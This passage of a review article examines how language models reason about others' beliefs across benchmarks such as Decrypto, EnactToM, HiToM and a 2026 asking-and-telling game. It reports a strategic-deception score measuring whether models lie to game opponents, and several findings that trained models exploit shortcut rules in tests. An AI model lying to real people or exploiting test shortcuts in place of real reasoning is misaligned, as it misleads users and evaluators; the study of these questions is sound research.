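Lupu, Willi and Foerster (2025), in *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind*, chose a word game to avoid long texts and object tracking. Alice and Bob share four secret keywords, numbered 1 to 4. Each turn, Alice receives a code of three different digits and gives a hint for each digit's keyword. Bob and Eve both try to work out the code. Eve doesn't know the keywords, but she can see the hints and codes from earlier turns, so Alice's hints have to be clear to Bob but obscure to Eve.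 If the keywords are "star, jazz, thunder, plane", Alice might convey 2-3-4 with "bass, Zeus, takeoff".

The reasoning models played better than the other models when each took over one role in ten recorded games by human teams. As Eve, DeepSeek-R1 intercepted 15 codes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking intercepted 14, compared with 10 for GPT-4o and about 8 for Llama 3.1 70B. As Bob, Claude won 17% of games and GPT-4o won 3%, while the original human players had won 40%.

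When the researchers asked the model playing Alice to predict Eve's guess, the reasoning models did badly. Eve found the code on about 52% of turns, but every model tested except Llama, including Claude 3.7 with thinking and o1 at high effort, predicted that she would find it on nearly every turn. They did so even on the first turn, when Eve has no earlier hints and can only guess among 24 codes. Reminding them that Eve doesn't know the keywords didn't help.

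Llama predicted Eve's exact guess less often than the other models did, but their mistake can raise their score on that measure. Eve guesses the correct code about half the time, so a model that always predicts that code will be right just as often. The claim that reasoning models do worse than older ones therefore depends on the measure, and largely on one older model. The mistake itself is still clear, and a heavy memory load can't explain it on the first turn.

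In another test, the researchers asked the model playing Eve to guess the keywords, then revealed them and asked what Eve or another interceptor would have guessed. Most models recognized that neither could have known the keywords, and Llama did slightly better than the others. No model reproduced its exact earlier guess more than 10% of the time. Matching the exact guess is a doubtful measure of theory of mind, because the researchers asked each question separately and the model couldn't see its earlier guess.

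### Noticing what a partner needs to know

In *EnactToM* (2026), Juneja, Lu and colleagues placed teams of models in a simulated house. Each model knew facts that the others didn't, could enter only some rooms and could send only a few messages. The researchers first ran each task with everyone's private information revealed and rejected any task the team still failed. In the actual test, teams had twice as many turns and messages as in that check.

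On the harder half of the tasks, the seven models, which included GPT-5.4 and o3, succeeded in 3% to 8% of single attempts. None completed any task in all three attempts, but three successes in a row would be very rare at those rates. The same models correctly answered 45% of questions about what their partners knew, which Juneja and colleagues interpret as a gap between stating beliefs and using them. But on the standard half, Gemini-Flash completed 43% of tasks and correctly answered only 28% of the questions. The gap may therefore arise partly because the researchers built the harder half mostly using examples of tasks that models had failed.

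Their review of 40 failures is more informative. In 7, a model had a fact that its partner needed but shared it only after the partner had acted on a wrong guess. In 8, a model finished a physical job without making sure that the right partner knew. The household work alone can't explain the failures, because the tasks became solvable when everyone's information was revealed. Keeping track of several partners' knowledge may have added to the failures.

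### Load, length or missing information?

Task length is a poor predictor of how well reasoning models do. GPT-5 kept up with people over 150 rounds of the inspection game, while o1 and Claude misjudged Eve on the first turn of Decrypto. Memory load affects scores within a task, as the notebook version of Hanabi shows, but it doesn't generally make reasoning models score lower than ordinary ones. They clearly outperform ordinary models in Hanabi, even though its memory load is heavy.

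Missing information fits the results better. Reasoning models did well in the persuasion game when they could see the target's mental state, but struggled when they had to ask for that information or notice that a partner lacked it. The Hanabi prompts listed what each player knew about their own cards. When Ramesh and colleagues left this out, models gave clues that repeated what their partners already knew.

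But missing information can't be the whole explanation. In Slater and colleagues' tasks, the goals specify exactly who should believe what, yet GPT-5 was the only reasoning model that did well. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 34% of the false-belief tasks, far fewer than people did. In Decrypto, nobody asks Eve anything, and reminding the models what she didn't know made no difference. The reasoning model's losses to partners that reacted to its moves look more like poor planning than missing information. Ordinary models also failed the household tasks, so those tasks don't show a weakness specific to reasoning models.

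Some newer models may be overcoming these problems. *Beyond Sally-Anne* (2026) tested models on a game in which players who know different things have to coordinate their choices. Weaker models often reasoned incoherently about the other player, even when prompted to consider what that player knew. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemma 4 31B consistently reasoned coherently and turned that reasoning into the right choices. Gemma's success suggests that a model doesn't have to be among the largest to do this.

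## Do errors grow with the length of the story or with the number of beliefs to update?

In Slater and colleagues' tasks, each extra goal added planning as well as beliefs to track. A 2026 experiment separated story length from the number of times anyone's knowledge changes, using a game in which a player has to decide whether someone needs information.

### A game of asking and telling

The model plays A, with B as its teammate and C and D as opponents. Each turn begins with a short story in which players enter and leave a room and move objects between closed containers. Players in the room know what happens there, while those outside learn only who enters and leaves. Each story ends with an announcement of which player will have to name the contents of which container.

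A can then ask or tell any player what is in a container, or pass. A's team loses half a point for asking or telling, and the answering player's team gains one point for a correct answer. Players are allowed to lie.

In one story, all four players start in a room with an empty bag, box and basket. B puts an apple in the bag and leaves. D moves the apple to the box and puts a ball in the bag. B will have to say what is in the bag. If A passes, B will say "apple" and score nothing. If A tells B about the ball, the team loses half a point for the message and gains one for B's correct answer. But if D had left the bag alone, B would have been right anyway, and telling B would have lost the team half a point for no gain.

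The researcher combined such stories into four conditions.

| Condition | What A has to work out | Best move |
|---|---|---|
| Self-knowledge | Whether A has stayed in the room or left while others remained | Pass if A stayed, ask B if A left |
| Teammate's knowledge | Whether B is still in the room or left before the contents changed | Pass if B stayed, tell B if B left |
| True versus false belief | Whether the contents changed after B left | Pass if they didn't, tell B if they did |
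| Teammate versus opponent | Whom to ask, and whether the player who must answer is on A's side | Ask or tell B, but never help an opponent |

Another measure, strategic deception, covers stories in which an opponent will have to answer. A should lie if the opponent would otherwise answer correctly, and save the half point if the opponent is already mistaken.

Few or none of the game's distinctive phrases appear in about 4.6 trillion tokens of publicly available training text, so the models probably hadn't seen this game, although they may have seen similar ones.

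### Results with and without thinking

The researcher tested 28 models, and also ten people, only to show that the tasks can be done. The people had no difficulty. Without thinking, only recent models matched the people at judging what others know, and no model passed the self-knowledge condition. With thinking, models did well on the conditions about other players, and some also reached the human level on self-knowledge.

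The table shows the percentage of correct moves for seven of the more capable models without thinking.

| Model | Teammate's knowledge | True versus false belief | Self-knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3 | 98.3 | 50.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98.3 | 60.0 | 50.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.7 | 60.0 | 50.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 76.7 | 53.3 | 50.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7 | 56.7 | 50.0 |
| GPT-4o | 90.0 | 63.3 | 62.5 |
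| DeepSeek V3.1 | 83.3 | 58.3 | 60.0 |

Six of these models did well on the teammate's knowledge but little better than chance on true versus false belief. The simple rule of telling B the contents whenever B is outside the room would produce this pattern. The rule is always right in the knowledge condition, where B is mistaken whenever absent, but right only half the time in the belief condition, where B has always left but is often still correct. High scores on the teammate's knowledge are therefore weak evidence that a model works out what B believes.

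Opus 4.6 made this mistake in a story where B watches an orange go into the bag and then leaves. Without thinking, it gave up half a point to tell B about the orange. With thinking, it reread the story, found that B had seen the orange go in, and passed.

Five of the seven models scored exactly 50% on self-knowledge, apparently because they always passed. In one of these stories, C puts an apple in the box, A leaves the room, and the game announces that A will have to say what is in the box. GPT-5 passed without thinking enabled, but with thinking it reasoned that the players who stayed behind could have moved the apple, so it asked B.

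But passing isn't obviously a mistake here. Asking B gains a net half point if B knows the answer and tells the truth. Passing gains one point if the apple is still in the box and nothing if it isn't, so passing scores higher on average if A thinks the apple is more than 50% likely to still be there. DeepSeek-R1 made roughly this calculation in one of its failed attempts. The low scores could therefore come from a guess about how often the other players move things, rather than a failure to see that they might have moved the apple.

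### More events or more changes in who knows what?

In one of the game's stories, A puts an apple in the bag, and B and C leave. A then puts a brick in the box, D moves it to the basket, and A moves it back. The game includes an announcement that C will have to say what is in the bag. The brick adds three events, but none affects what anyone knows about the bag. If C instead came back, watched someone replace the apple with the brick and left again, the story would be just as long, but what C knows about the bag would change.

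The researcher varied story length and the number of knowledge changes separately. Some stories had extra events that left everyone's relevant knowledge unchanged, while others had extra changes in who knew what without being longer. When models answered without thinking, the extra events had small and inconsistent effects. The extra changes in knowledge lowered accuracy on what the teammate knew and on telling true beliefs from false ones, but only among models that could do these tasks in the first place.

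The average for all 22 models tested without thinking shows no such effect. On the teammate's knowledge, the models got 68.1% right with the basic stories, 70.2% with extra events, and 67.1% with a set that had few changes in who knew what. Many of these models were close to guessing, so they had little accuracy to lose. Looking for an effect of load only in models that can do the task is reasonable, but it leaves few models to support the conclusion. The researcher calls the evidence suggestive.

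The result fits what is known about how models compute. Extra events about a brick lengthen the input, but a network can largely ignore them if its attention picks out the events that involve the bag. It can't ignore extra changes in knowledge this way. If C leaves the room twice, the model has to compare C's last departure with the last change to the bag, and the earlier departure is a lure, much like a letter in the wrong position in the n-back task. If one change depends on another, the model may also need more sequential steps than fit in one forward pass.

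Models that thought before choosing a move also did worse as the load grew, and for them extra events could hurt performance, not just extra changes in knowledge. Their thinking often goes back over the facts of the story and the rules of the game, so a longer story gives them more to write out and more chances to make a mistake. They still did much better overall than models without thinking, so in this game writing things out helped more than it hurt.

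The exception was self-knowledge, where neither kind of load affected the thinking models, perhaps because A only has to notice having left the room. Scores on this condition also didn't correlate with scores on the others, with general ability or with a model's release date. They were more closely related to how a model worded its thinking. Models did worse when they called the player "you" and better when they wrote "I", although those that used "I" very often tended to claim knowledge they didn't have. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that some models treated their own character as knowing everything the story mentions.

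The load experiment has no version without minds, so it can't show whether changes in knowledge are hard to track because they concern knowledge or simply because the model has to keep something up to date. A suitable control would replace B with a notice on the door listing the bag's contents, which someone updates only occasionally, so that it goes out of date just as B's belief does. Guo and colleagues' parcel logs, which involve no minds, suggest that updating alone can cause many errors.

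### Listing what everyone knows

To find out why models failed when they had no thinking time, the researcher replaced the story with a list of what each player knew or believed. For the story about the apple and the ball, the list would include "A knows the bag contains a ball" and "B believes the bag contains an apple." The rules and points stayed the same.

When the seven models from the table were told what everyone believed, their average accuracy rose from 64.3% to 97.4% on true versus false belief, from 89.3% to 98.1% on the teammate's knowledge, from 53.2% to 91.9% on self-knowledge, and from 60.9% to 76.6% on teammate versus opponent. These models had therefore understood the rules and could usually choose the right move once they had this information.

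But the list states the beliefs themselves, which removes the need for both memory and inference, so it doesn't show which one was the problem. If the list had given only who was in the room at each point, a gain on true versus false belief would have been better evidence of a memory problem.

For self-knowledge, the list contains even more of the answer. A is told what the container held when A left, and then, "Things can happen while you are out of the room," which is nearly the whole inference that the models had failed to make. With this list, six of the seven models got every question right, while DeepSeek V3.1 fell from 60.0% to 43.3%.

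The list rarely helped weaker models. In the seven weakest models still available, average accuracy on true versus false belief rose from 42.9% to 50.2%, and only Kimi K2 improved consistently. Two models did worse than chance, apparently because they misread the list as an answer key. All seven almost always answered a simple comprehension question correctly, so they could read the list but couldn't use it to choose a good move.

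Even with the list, the capable models seldom deceived their opponents, and their score on strategic deception rose only from 14.8% to 28.6%. A low score may reflect unwillingness to lie. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lied less than their predecessors, even with thinking. The researcher thinks training in good character may be the reason.

### Asking a question instead of requiring a move

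In another control, the researcher kept the original stories but asked six of the capable models a question with a one-word answer. When B was mistaken about what was in the container, the models correctly answered what B believed 99.7% of the time. They correctly answered whether B knew for certain what the container held 95.0% of the time, but whether they themselves knew for certain only 61.5% of the time.

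Poor memory doesn't easily explain the result for B's beliefs. Opus 4.6 answered every question about B's false beliefs correctly but made the right move in only 60% of the stories about true and false beliefs. Both tests used the same kind of story, and the model didn't think before responding in either. It could work out B's belief when asked, but often didn't use it to choose a move.

There are two likely reasons. First, as in any spectator test, the question reveals that B's belief matters. Second, choosing a move takes more steps, because the model has to work out B's belief, compare it with the real contents and decide whether speaking is worth half a point, all before writing its first word. Both the list of beliefs and thinking would help with either problem. The researcher concludes that models have trouble tracking what people know in a form the models can use for further reasoning.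 On this account, the usual Sally-Anne question misses the failure because it asks only for the belief.

The earlier objection to the self-knowledge condition doesn't apply to the question about the models' own knowledge. That question involves no points, so a model can't do badly on it by making a reasonable bet. GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6 still each answered only 52.5% of these questions correctly, while the weakest models averaged 73.8%, so general ability didn't help.

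A heavy memory load can't explain this failure either, since A needs to remember only one departure. The researcher attributes it to difficulty taking one's own perspective as a player, and notes that children develop a similar ability only after age five. However, the stories also differ in what they reveal. The story describes the change that B missed, but it can't describe a change that A missed, because A is outside and hears only about entrances and exits. The model therefore has to allow for unmentioned events, whereas readers of ordinary stories can usually assume that they have been told everything important. The gap between 95.0% and 61.5% may reflect this difference as well as the difference between oneself and others.

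### Counting what a story requires a reader to track

The game shows that two stories of the same length can differ in difficulty. In *A Notion of Complexity for Theory of Mind via Discrete World Models*, Huang, La Malfa and colleagues (2024) proposed a way to calculate how much a reader must track in a story. They took the idea partly from cognitive load theory, which distinguishes a problem's inherent difficulty from the difficulty added by its presentation.

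They start with whatever the question is about, which may be the place of an object or someone's belief about that place. They then divide the story into as few stretches as possible, with a new stretch each time that thing changes. If the question is about a belief, the person's leaving the room also starts a new stretch, because from then on the person can't see what happens. The number of stretches is the number of relevant states. The reader doesn't need to track anything else, but still has to notice that it is irrelevant, so the formula counts those other states at a discount:

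complexity = T_relevant + τ × T_irrelevant

T_relevant is the number of relevant states, T_irrelevant is the total number of states of everything else, and τ is a discount that Huang and colleagues set between 0.05 and 0.2.

The basic Sally-Anne story has three events: Sally puts the marble in the basket, she leaves, and Anne moves the marble to the box. Sally's departure doesn't affect where the marble is, so a question about its location has two relevant states. Her departure does affect where she thinks the marble is, so a question about her belief has three. With τ at 0.1, the complexity is 2 + 0.1 × 3 = 2.3 for the location question and 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 3.2 for the belief question.

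If someone also moves a spoon ten times, the spoon has eleven states, and the complexity of the question about Sally rises by 1.1, to 4.3. If instead Sally comes back and sees the marble, leaves again, and Anne moves the marble once more, the complexity rises to 6 + 0.1 × 3 = 6.3. Three events that bear on Sally's belief therefore add nearly three times as much as ten that don't. The formula thus assumes the same difference between kinds of load that appeared in the 2026 game for models without thinking. But Huang and colleagues chose the discount rather than estimating it from the models' errors.

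To apply the formula, they labeled 50 problems from each of five tests by hand, and they report a strong correlation between a test's complexity and the error rates of four models from 2023 and 2024. The table shows their average counts, the complexity calculated with τ = 0.1, and the best accuracy they report for step-by-step reasoning. The table's MindGames test is a set of logic puzzles unrelated to Moore and colleagues' persuasion game.

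| Test | Relevant states | Irrelevant states | Complexity | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FANToM | 2.44 | 59.42 | 8.4 | 40% |
| Adv-CSFB | 3.24 | 2.86 | 3.5 | 71% |
| ToMi | 2.62 | 4.27 | 3.0 | 63% |
| MindGames | 1.22 | 5.24 | 1.7 | 55% |
| SocialIQa | 1.00 | 1.14 | 1.1 | 74% |

The accuracies in the table give a correlation of about 0.8 between complexity and error rate, but this depends entirely on FANToM. Among the other four tests, the correlation is close to zero. Adv-CSFB, a set of altered false-belief stories, is the second most complex test and also the second easiest. The formula therefore identifies FANToM as unusually hard but doesn't predict the order of difficulty among the others.

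FANToM also gets its high complexity from states that a reader doesn't need to track. By relevant states alone, it would come third. If irrelevant material is what makes FANToM hard, this contradicts the result from the game, where extra events hardly mattered when models answered without thinking. Scale might explain the difference, since dozens of conversational remarks may be harder to ignore than a few moves of a brick. FANToM may also be hard for reasons that the formula leaves out, such as having to list everyone who knows something. Huang and colleagues observe that irrelevant states only partly influence performance.

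The count of relevant states was more useful for deciding how to help a model. The researchers split each story into parts and had the model describe the situation and what everyone knew after each part. The number of parts that worked best for GPT-3.5 was close to the number of relevant states: one for MindGames and SocialIQa, three for ToMi and FANToM, and four for Adv-CSFB. Splitting the story raised the best accuracy on FANToM from 40% to 58%, but lowered it from 74% to 69% on SocialIQa, where there is nothing to update.

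In one of their examples, GPT-4 made a tracking error even though the story was short. Isabella moves some pajamas from a bottle to a drawer, and Benjamin then leaves the room. Reasoning step by step, GPT-4 wrote that Benjamin had left before the move and concluded that he would expect Isabella to look in the bottle. That conclusion would have been correct if Benjamin had left first. When the model had to describe the situation after each part of the story, it answered correctly.

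Any count of states also depends on who is reading. Yi, Zhu and colleagues (2026) make this objection in *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks*, using the example of a Picasso portrait. A person sees a face at once, while an intelligent alien who had never seen a face would have to track many separate shapes. One research group's count therefore can't fully predict how hard a story will be for a particular model or person.

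### Should a test remove the need to track beliefs?

Yi and colleagues argue that current tests mostly measure how well a model keeps track of what has happened in a story. They had GPT-4o translate each story into a list of events in a formal planning language. A program with fixed rules then worked out the state of the world after each event and rejected any event that was impossible at that point. GPT-4o then used the program's record to answer the question.

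On MMToM-QA, a test about people searching for things at home, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 61.4% with ordinary step-by-step reasoning to 88.3% with its own list of events and the program's record, compared with 82.5% for people. On MuMa-ToM, which involves several people, it rose from 41.8% to 88.8%, compared with 93.5% for people. With the list but not the program's record, GPT-4o scored 77.4% and 79.6%. So most of the gain came from turning the story into a list, and a smaller part from keeping track of what followed.

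If a program with no knowledge of people can nearly close the gap, the difficulty may have had little to do with understanding people. A researcher who wants to measure social inference should then supply the record and, as Yi and colleagues recommend when doing so, keep the questions that models still get wrong. They looked at 40 of GPT-4o's remaining mistakes and attributed 27 to faulty reasoning from a correct record. In one story, Karen sees chips in the microwave and doesn't take them, and the model inferred that she had been looking for chips.

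However, the program does more than keep records. Under its rules, anyone present when someone speaks has heard the remark, and its record lists who has seen each object and heard each remark. Working out who has seen or heard something is a large part of what a false-belief question tests. The program has no knowledge of people beyond these rules, which the researchers worked out in advance.

The record also helped less with questions about beliefs than with questions about goals on MMToM-QA. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 85.3% to 91.0% on beliefs and from 43.5% to 85.7% on goals. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on beliefs hardly changed, at about 93%. A reliable record is especially useful for questions about goals, because working out what someone is looking for requires knowing which cupboards they have opened and what was in them. These results support supplying a record of events, but they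 aren't good evidence that models fail at questions about beliefs because they lose track of events.

*Dynamic Theory of Mind as a Temporal Memory Problem* (Nguyen, Phan and Gonzalez, 2026) argues the opposite view, that theory of mind includes remembering what other people used to believe. In one example, Alex wants to book a restaurant table for the same day and then learns that the restaurant requires 24 hours' notice. Someone who remembers only Alex's current belief can't explain why Alex didn't call yesterday.

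Nguyen and colleagues had language models write conversations in which a character's belief changes at a planned point, then gave six models multiple-choice questions about them. The six models correctly answered 63.9% of questions about beliefs after the change, but only 27.7% of those about beliefs before it, where guessing would get 25%. The researchers attribute this to interference from the newer belief. Wang and Sun found the reverse error in their experiment, where models gave old values instead of the latest one. Nguyen and colleagues also relied on language models to check the questions, so some of the answers may not be clear from the conversation. The models tested were small or old, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, and none was a reasoning model. The size of the gap may therefore not hold for current models, but the example of Alex is enough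 to support the argument.

Both views are right about different parts of the task. Remembering that the brick went from the box to the basket requires no understanding of anyone, so a test of social reasoning can supply that information and still measure the same thing. But a model makes a social inference each time it recognizes that C has just learned something, or that what B learned earlier is no longer true. A test that supplies those conclusions no longer measures whether the model can draw them. In the 2026 game, models that answered without thinking did worse when there were more changes in who knew what, while extra movements of objects had little effect. These models therefore struggled mainly with the part of tracking that can't be removed without also removing some of the social reasoning.

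## Does it matter how the extra computation is spent?

Gong and colleagues capped the model's thinking or removed the answer options, but still left the model to decide what to think about. Other methods use the extra computation to track the characters' mental states, for example by having the model note what each character perceives, or by generating many answers and choosing among them. Researchers have also trained models on questions about beliefs. These methods often raise scores considerably, but few experiments compare them with an equal amount of ordinary thinking.

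### Following one character's thoughts

Thought-tracing, which Kim, Sclar and colleagues introduced in *Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2025), follows one character through a story and keeps several guesses about what that character is thinking. A language model does the judging and writing:

1. The model separates the character's actions from the rest of the story and writes down what the character perceived at each point.
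2. It proposes four hypotheses about the character's mind, each with a weight of 25%.
3. At each later point, it updates every hypothesis to fit what the character has perceived and done.
4. When the character acts, the model rates how likely that action would be under each hypothesis, from "very likely (around 90%)" to "very unlikely (below 10%)". These ratings become the new weights, scaled to add up to one.
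5. If a few hypotheses hold most of the weight, the program draws a new set of four in proportion to the weights, so unlikely ones tend to disappear. If the four become too similar, the model rewords them.
6. The model summarizes the weighted hypotheses for each point and adds the summaries to the story as notes.

Suppose David opens the fridge, and the hypotheses are that he wants milk, juice, a book or his keys. If the model rates the action 90% likely under each of the first two and 10% under each of the others, the weights become 45%, 45%, 5% and 5%.

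The model sees the test question only after the notes are finished. It then answers from the story and the notes, directly or step by step. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on ParaphrasedToMi (the reworded Sally-Anne stories that o3-mini had trouble with) and MMToM-QA (the test about people searching for things at home).

| Model and method | ParaphrasedToMi | MMToM-QA |
|---|---|---|
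| GPT-4o | 59.5 | 56.5 |
| GPT-4o, step by step | 67.0 | 56.0 |
| GPT-4o, thought-tracing | 76.0 | 60.0 |
| GPT-4o, thought-tracing, then step by step | 74.3 | 69.0 |
| o1, high effort | 73.0 | 76.5 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 64.0 | 71.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 68.3 | 49.0 |

With thought-tracing, GPT-4o matched o1 on the reworded stories but not on MMToM-QA, where o1's lead came mostly from questions about goals. When a character kept seeing an object and leaving it, models using thought-tracing often guessed that the character was looking for it. GPT-4o made the same mistake about Karen and the chips in Yi and colleagues' experiment.

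Most of the benefit on the reworded stories came from the notes about perception. When Kim and colleagues left these out, scores fell by 16.2 points for GPT-4o, 12.8 for Llama 3.3 70B and 19.5 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Thought-tracing had added 16.5, 14.0 and 19.5 points, so almost none of the gain remained. Giving all hypotheses equal weight lowered scores by only 2 to 4 points. The weights mattered more for Gemini on MMToM-QA, where removing them lowered the score by 9 points and removing the perception notes lowered it by 2.

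The perception notes help with both memory and inference. The model has to infer that someone outside the room missed a move, and the note then preserves that conclusion. Unlike the lists of beliefs supplied in the game of asking and telling, these notes can contain the model's own mistakes.

### Do wrong answers take more thinking?

On the reworded stories, all the reasoning models wrote more for questions about beliefs than for factual ones. They also wrote more when they got a belief question wrong than when they got it right. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 9.7 separate lines of thought before a wrong answer and 6.2 before a right one.

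The pattern didn't hold on MMToM-QA, where wrong answers used about as many tokens as right ones, or fewer. R1's averages for the two were 6.8 and 6.5 lines of thought. So long thinking about other minds isn't generally a sign of a mistake. On the reworded stories, harder questions may have caused both the extra thinking and the errors.

Kim and colleagues also report that GPT-4o with thought-tracing produced far shorter reasoning than R1 or o1 at medium or high effort on the reworded stories. But they don't specify in the main text whether the reported length includes all the intermediate steps. With four hypotheses, a ten-step story requires about forty updates and up to forty likelihood ratings, so the shorter reported reasoning doesn't show that the method used less computation.

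### Building one view inside another

Thought-tracing follows one mind at a time, whereas Lei and colleagues designed their procedure for nested beliefs. It raised GPT-5.4's HiToM score by 22 points. Before building one character's view inside another's, the procedure records the facts after each event, including where the object is and who is in the room. It then replaces whatever a character couldn't observe with what that character last believed.

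To test how much the recorded facts mattered, the researchers replaced them with a growing list of the events each character had observed, so the model had to work out which facts still held. Accuracy on HiToM fell by 7 points for GPT-5.4, about a third of the gain from the procedure, and by 4.3 points for Gemini 3 Flash, about two thirds of its gain. A substantial part of the benefit therefore came from keeping an up-to-date record. The rest came from separating the characters' views, which is closer to social inference, although the task supplies the rules the procedure uses to determine who can observe what.

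Using more tokens didn't always improve accuracy. Lei and colleagues also tested TimeToM, an older method that arranges the story and the characters' beliefs on a timeline. With Gemini 3 Flash, TimeToM used about 7,500 tokens per question and got 87.8% right, while ordinary step-by-step reasoning used 1,100 and got 92.3%. Lei and colleagues' own procedure used 9,400 tokens and got 98.5%, but they didn't test ordinary step-by-step reasoning at that length, so it's unclear how much of the gain it could have matched.

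### Choosing among many attempts

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *DEL-ToM*, spent the extra computation on repeated attempts and used formal logic to train a model that checks them. Dynamic epistemic logic represents a belief by the situations, or worlds, that a person considers possible. The person believes whatever is true in all of them. An event creates new worlds by pairing each old world *w* with each event *e* that could happen in it. If an arrow points to what a person considers possible, the rule for the new arrows is:

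(w, e) → (v, f) exactly when w → v and e → f

Before Anne moves the marble, there is only one world, with the marble in the basket. After Sally has left, either Anne moves the marble or nothing happens, which gives two new worlds. The marble is in the box in one, which is the actual world, and still in the basket in the other. Sally's arrow leads from the actual world to the one where nothing happened, so she believes the marble is in the basket. Anne's arrow leads from the actual world back to itself. Following Anne's arrow and then Sally's also leads to the world where the marble is in the basket, so Anne thinks Sally thinks it is there.

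Wu and colleagues generated 20,000 questions with HiToM's story generator and had GPT-4o-mini answer them step by step. They used the generator's logic to label each step as correct or incorrect, then trained an 8-billion-parameter verifier on these labels. At test time, a small model wrote up to 1,024 full solutions to each question, stating the relevant belief after every event. The verifier scored the steps, and the final answer with the highest total score across all solutions was selected.

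| Model | HiToM, one attempt | HiToM, many attempts with the verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 44.3% | 60.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 55.5% | 64.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 75.1% | 84.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 36.1% | 60.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 47.4% | 81.0% |

Keeping notes can't explain the gain, because the model wrote down a belief after every event even in a single attempt. The number of attempts alone can't explain it either, because taking a majority vote among them didn't improve accuracy. Wu and colleagues attribute the failure of voting to the dynamic, social nature of the task. A simpler explanation is that a small model makes the same mistake in most attempts, so the majority answer is wrong.

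The verifier may have learned a shortcut rather than sound reasoning about beliefs. Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, found that a simple rule gets 95% of HiToM questions right, and 99% at third and fourth order. The rule is to answer with the place where the object was when the first person mentioned in the question left. A verifier trained on stories from the same generator could learn to favor answers that fit this rule.

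In another version of the method, the verifier chose among partial answers as Qwen3-8B wrote them. The model's score on fourth-order questions rose from 57.8% to 95.0%, but its score on where the object really was fell from 96.5% to 80.0%. This result looks suspicious, because a verifier that improved the tracking of events shouldn't lower the score on the easiest questions.

Wu and colleagues also tested the verifier on false-belief stories handwritten by the psychologist Michal Kosinski. Qwen3-4B improved from 84.4% to 89.4% and Qwen3-8B from 84.8% to 88.8%, so the verifier learned something that carries over to other stories, though these are also about hidden contents and moved objects.

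### Do small models match larger ones at equal cost?

With the verifier, Llama 3.2 3B scored 81.0%, compared with 60.4% for Qwen3-8B in one attempt. But this comparison doesn't account for how much computation each used. Hariri and colleagues argue that researchers should evaluate the whole system that produces an answer and count all the computation it uses, which here includes the verifier's.

A model's computation per token is roughly proportional to its number of parameters, whether it is processing or generating text. Each attempt by a 4-billion-parameter model, checked by an 8-billion-parameter verifier, therefore takes about as much computation as an answer of the same length from a 12-billion-parameter model. Six attempts take about as much as one answer from a 72-billion-parameter model, and 1,024 attempts take about 170 times that. Wu and colleagues found that accuracy rose with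 the number of attempts, but they didn't compare small and large models using equal computation.

*Scaling LLMs' Social Reasoning* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) more directly compared the effects of model size and thinking, though it also did not equalize computation. It sorted questions from HiToM and two similar tests into an easier and a harder set.

| Model | Easier set | Harder set |
|---|---|---|
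| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% | 40% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 75% | 52% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 81% | 54% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 93% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, trained on long solutions | 81% | 68% |
| The same, with a second pass | 88% | 77% |

More than doubling the size of Qwen2.5-32B added only 2 points on the harder set, while R1 scored 23 points higher than V3, the model DeepSeek built it from. Hou and colleagues conclude that thinking longer helps much more than increasing model size. But R1 also had extra training, so thinking time may not account for the whole difference.

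In Gong and colleagues' experiment, R1 did far worse than V3 on HiToM's fourth-order questions. But in Hou and colleagues' test, R1 averaged 88% on those questions and V3 averaged 43%. This reversal is much easier to explain if Gong and colleagues' output limit cut off R1's answers than if long thinking itself confuses R1.

Hou and colleagues trained the 32-billion-parameter model on 1,347 long solutions to problems in mathematics, programming and a guessing game. None of the problems came from a social reasoning test, yet the model gained 16 points on the harder set (last two rows of the table). Either practice at long reasoning also helps the model reason about beliefs, or the test questions mostly require careful tracking of events.

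For the second pass, the model received its first solution and a reminder to consider the order of events and the characters' beliefs. The second pass added another 9 points on the harder set. Hou and colleagues didn't test a second pass with a neutral reminder, so the gain may come from rechecking the work rather than from thinking about beliefs.

### Training on questions about beliefs

Training a small model takes a lot of computation up front, but the trained model can then answer without hundreds of attempts. *TimeHC-RL* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on social questions lets a 7-billion-parameter model rival DeepSeek-R1 and o3. Other studies have examined whether such training improves reasoning or just teaches models to exploit patterns in the tests.

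In *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* (2025), Lu, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on 3,200 questions from two sets of generated stories. The reward depended only on the answer and its format, as in DeepSeek's procedure. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's HiToM score rose from 40.7% to 79.2% while its responses became 88% shorter. Models this small often repeated the answer or imitated the prompt instead of writing out their reasoning.

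The largest models kept reasoning at length, but their reasoning didn't improve as much as their answers. After training, the best one answered 94.5% of a set of fourth-order questions correctly, compared with 58.7% for DeepSeek-V3. But GPT-4.1 rated the trained model's reasoning lower for coherence and accuracy, at 0.72 out of 1 compared with 0.83 for V3. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose from 30.5% to 77.3% when it received the trained model's reasoning without the conclusion, so that reasoning still contained useful information.

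The models didn't need written reasoning to score this well. When Lu and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model only to reproduce correct answers, it scored 87.3% on HiToM, compared with 83.3% after reinforcement learning. This is possible because a model can learn the rule that Zhong and colleagues found and apply it without working out anyone's beliefs.

Sarangi and Salam (2025), in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, found further signs of such shortcuts. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on first- to third-order HiToM questions got 73% right at first order and 94% at fourth order, which it had never trained on. Training on one type of FANToM question raised the score on that type from 27% to over 90%, but didn't help the model list who knew something in the same conversations. No combination of training sets clearly improved performance on OpenToM, a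 separate set of stories. The trained models scored between 56.9% and 61.8%, and the untrained model scored 59.2% when told to reason step by step.

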